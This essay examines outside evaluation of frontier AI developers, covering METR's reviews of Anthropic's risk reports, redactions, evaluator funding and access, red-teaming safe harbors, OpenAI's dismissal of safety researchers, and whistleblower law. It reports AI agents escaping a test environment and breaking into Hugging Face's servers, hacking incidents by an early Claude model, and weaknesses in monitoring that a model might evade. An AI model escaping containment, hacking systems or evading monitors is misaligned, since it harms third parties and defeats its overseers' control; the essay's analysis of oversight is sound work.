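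Some evaluators build their own case about a model's risks, while others criticise the company's. Criticism takes less time, but it relies mostly on evidence the company chose. In May 2026, for instance, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument was based partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly worded, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of the model automating a major field, suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

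Government institutes can test models before release, but this may also depend on the company's consent. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Some people in Britain feared that only the US government would now review frontier models. Its reviews might not tell the public much, since the Trump administration had declined to publish its framework for AI security.

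### Testing without the company's permission

Academics who use the public service must accept the company's terms, which commonly forbid bypassing safeguards or collecting answers automatically in bulk. A researcher may need to do both to find out whether criminals could misuse a model. A company can close the account of anyone who breaks its terms, and could sue. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could produce near-copies of film stills.

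In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor, Southen and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test models in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The promise not to suspend accounts is probably more useful, because researchers are much more likely to lose an account than to be sued.

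A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so the proposal would limit the promises to people who follow published rules, such as avoiding harm to users and telling the company about a flaw before making it public. Universities or non-profit groups could vouch for researchers in advance, which would also make it harder for a company to give access only to people it expects to be friendly. But arranging this takes time, and it would not help a journalist or a user who finds a serious fault by chance.

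OpenAI promised not to sue security researchers who followed its rules, and later extended the promise to academic research on model safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also pay people to find ways round their safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single method that would get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so any weaknesses they found might not become public.

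In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes for others, published a standard promise to protect good-faith AI research, but it protects researchers only from companies that choose to adopt it. American copyright law has not provided broader protection either. In 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to recommend an exemption for generative AI research from the ban on breaking digital locks. It concluded that the ban was not the obstacle, and that researchers' difficulties came largely from the companies' terms and account suspensions.

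### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic began bringing in "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with about as much access as an employee. They can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and question staff directly, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The consulting firm Accenture provides the first team through its AI business, Faculty. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

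In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic explained that it can't make all its safety information public because some would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this material and give the public their reasoned conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that METR had a team of six at the company and that Anthropic could not veto their findings.

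Anthropic pays Accenture, and an evaluator that depends on a client for money has a reason to go easy on it. Anthropic accepts that this is a problem. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's list of what evaluators need includes independence, which it says rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees. But in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help Accenture's clients use Claude, so Accenture also has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

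*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat which suggests that how auditors are paid matters a great deal. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

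The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund. Smoke measurements are also easier to repeat than judgements about whether a model might deceive its developer. Gujarat had plenty of auditors to assign, while few organisations know how to assess a frontier model. Still, AI companies could adopt the main idea fairly easily by paying into a common fund and letting somebody else assign the reviewers.

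METR avoids the most direct conflict of interest by refusing payment. For its work at Anthropic it accepted only free use of Claude, mainly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But it still needs companies to invite it back. In early 2026 it ran a trial assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that wanting to keep good relations with the companies affected some of its judgement calls. This suggests that pooled funding would not be enough unless evaluators also had a right to return.

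Evaluators don't yet have agreed standards for what they should see or how they should report it. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found doubts about the science of evaluation and about evaluators' independence. AVERI, an organisation that Miles Brundage started in January 2026 after leaving OpenAI, is trying to set standards. It has defined four levels of assurance, from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

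*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that an Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. The auditors will check whether a company complies with its obligations, a narrower question than whether its models are safe. Because each company commissions its own audit, the law does not remove the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment dealt with.

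### Who decides what evaluators can publish?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside reviewers should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them. OpenAI made a similar promise a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters, citing two people who knew about the talks, reported that until at least 5 October both companies had been asking for strict control over what reviewers could publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

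The companies were afraid that evaluators would reveal trade secrets, either in their reports or by taking them to a competitor. Evaluators embedded in a company can learn much more than someone with a test account, and the same few organisations may review several competitors. The proposals under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators and forbidding anyone to work at two laboratories at once. The ban seems reasonable, though experts are already scarce and it would leave fewer available. Having staff watch could defeat the purpose of embedding evaluators, because employees may be less willing to describe problems in front of a company minder.

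Both companies disputed the account, at least in part. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that a firm new to the work needs Anthropic's approval for its reports until it knows the models better. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports and said it normally removes confidential details and lets reviewers disclose any large cuts. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

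Even after Anthropic's reply, its practice falls short of Amodei's promise, which did not exclude new firms. New evaluators also have the least power to resist an unreasonable cut. OpenAI's position is easier to defend, provided that reviewers can always disclose a cut and say whether it affects the overall findings. Companies will evidently accept arrangements other than strict control. Stan mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, which states that laboratories already using it let review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent.

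METR's recent work at Anthropic shows how such terms operate. It published three documents in October and November 2026:

| METR's document | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the risk report's section on misalignment, 20 October | The private version of the report | Veto the review or remove any part | Removed nothing; METR made minor changes after its comments |
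| Review of the section on automated research, 5 November | The private version and extensive internal data | Remove non-public information | METR described every removal that mattered to its conclusions |
| Assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up, 5 November | Internal data and staff interviews over 11 weeks | Remove non-public information | Removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

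Anthropic had the most formal power over the first review but did not use it. It made heavy cuts to the third document, for which METR had much more access and so could have revealed more confidential information. Greater access can therefore make a reviewer's conclusions better informed while outside readers see less of the supporting evidence.

### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers its models up to 15 July. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that act against their developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". The public version of the report is redacted, with an explanation of how the company decides what to redact.

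In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) compared Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low with the evidence in the private version of the report. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

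This "low" is much less reassuring than it sounds. Good training may keep a model safe as it improves, but a model that is safe because it is not very capable becomes more dangerous with every improvement, and Anthropic's models were improving quickly.

The private version also lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. The company uses automated systems to examine what its models have done in internal work, usually afterwards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to conclude that this monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

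Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing what a monitor fails to notice could help a person, or even a model, evade the monitor. But the cuts still made the company look better. An evaluator should therefore be able to say in which direction a redaction misleads, even if it can't reveal the content. METR was able to do that, but it could not show readers the examples, so they have to trust its judgement of how serious the failures were.

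METR described its review as relatively lightweight. METR worked only from the private report, without the employee-like access that Anthropic announced that month, so it could find weaknesses in the evidence Anthropic had written down but had little means of finding evidence Anthropic had overlooked.

The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the public version, AI made this work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have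 been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence accurately summarised the central estimate but left out the uncertainty. That matters because a company's safety rules often depend on whether it has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

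METR then made its own assessment of the speed-up. Its staff put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people between August and October, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny, their estimates were:

- 1.9 times the earlier rate on Anthropic's combined benchmark score, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8
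- between 1.1 and 2.9 times under other reasonable choices of analysis
- 1.4 times when the calculation also included other developers' models

METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. These figures show that the conclusion is uncertain, but readers can't see most of the evidence that persuaded METR to settle on 2. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the loss more serious, because other experts might have interpreted it differently.

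Readers can place more trust in a redacted report when an outside group has reviewed the full version. In March 2026 METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes what Anthropic planned to remove and judges that the report generally represented its evidence clearly.

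### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from employees, who know which records to ask for and which official accounts are incomplete. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for sharing confidential information with an outside safety group. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI told the newspaper that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

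The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, then gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said he had been told the reason was the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak said that "talking to METR" was part of his job.

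Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. According to the letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

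Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers shared or which rule they broke. An employee with permission to talk to an evaluator may still share something the evaluator has no right to see, such as a customer's data, and OpenAI would be entitled to act on that. But if Korbak's account is complete, OpenAI invited an evaluator to investigate a serious incident and then dismissed an employee over his contact with that evaluator.

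The dismissals can affect other staff whichever side is right. The dismissed researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who knows only that three colleagues lost their jobs after contact with outsiders may decide to tell METR as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this effect without revealing confidential information by publishing a clear rule on what staff may discuss with evaluators and letting evaluators interview them in private.

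AI researchers have more influence over their employers than most workers do. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had criticised. At Anthropic, several employees publicly supported a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned and attacked the company's safety practices. Famous researchers can speak openly because any competitor would hire them. Junior staff and people who depend on the company for a visa need legal protection more.

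### What protection do whistleblowers have?

California's SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers at frontier developers. It covers those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

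- The company's activities create a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
- The company has broken SB 53 itself.

The company may not punish the employee for such a report or use a contract to prevent it. If employees show that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

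SB 53 does not protect reports made to outside evaluators. If Korbak lost his job for what he told METR, the law would probably not help him unless he had also reported a qualifying danger to one of the people or authorities it lists. It also does not cover most of a company's staff. An engineer who happens to notice that a monitoring system is switched off may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal acts, although much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

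European protection is wider in some ways. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors as well as employees, so it could cover an embedded evaluator. People can report to their employer or directly to an authority, but a private evaluator does not count as an authority. The directive protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when there is an imminent danger or an authority has failed to act.

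One reason to keep the list of recipients short is that a company has to be able to stop employees from giving its secrets to anyone who claims to be studying safety. But an evaluator that the company has already invited in and that has signed a confidentiality agreement poses much less risk. Legislators could add such evaluators to the list without giving employees a general right to leak.

### Models that only the company uses

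Most outside checks on a model begin when a company releases it. Until then, academics can't buy access, users can't notice faults and nobody outside the company can compare the model with its competitors. Most legal duties to publish also begin at release. Large developers send California regulators summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but the public doesn't receive these summaries.

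Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, its strongest model outside the company. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. The disclosure was voluntary, and without it the public might never have known that the model existed.

A model can cause harm before its release. The fourth of Anthropic's hacking incidents happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which the company released the following month. No outside test of the released model would have revealed the incident. Anthropic itself did not discover it until August, after it had written the model's system card.

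Companies also use their newest models to write code, run experiments and monitor other models. A model with hidden faults could affect the company's own safety work, or the training of later models, while customers were still using an older one. METR examined this internal use in a trial with four companies in early 2026, which was possible only because the companies agreed to take part.

Even companies' own disclosures can be out of date. Anthropic's risk report came out a month after the last date it covered, and METR's first review followed two months later. By then, according to loss figures Jared Kaplan published in December, Anthropic had trained at least two stronger models. An embedded evaluator can follow such models as they develop, which is probably the best argument for having one.

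Requiring a full outside review of every unreleased model would be impractical, because a laboratory trains many experimental versions and abandons most of them. It would be more workable to review a model when a company gives it to many of its staff or lets it act for long periods without supervision. Anthropic already has a process for reviewing models before internal use, described in its risk report. Outsiders would learn more if an independent evaluator took part in that review and could publish when it happened and what it concluded, even if the model's name and technical details stayed secret.
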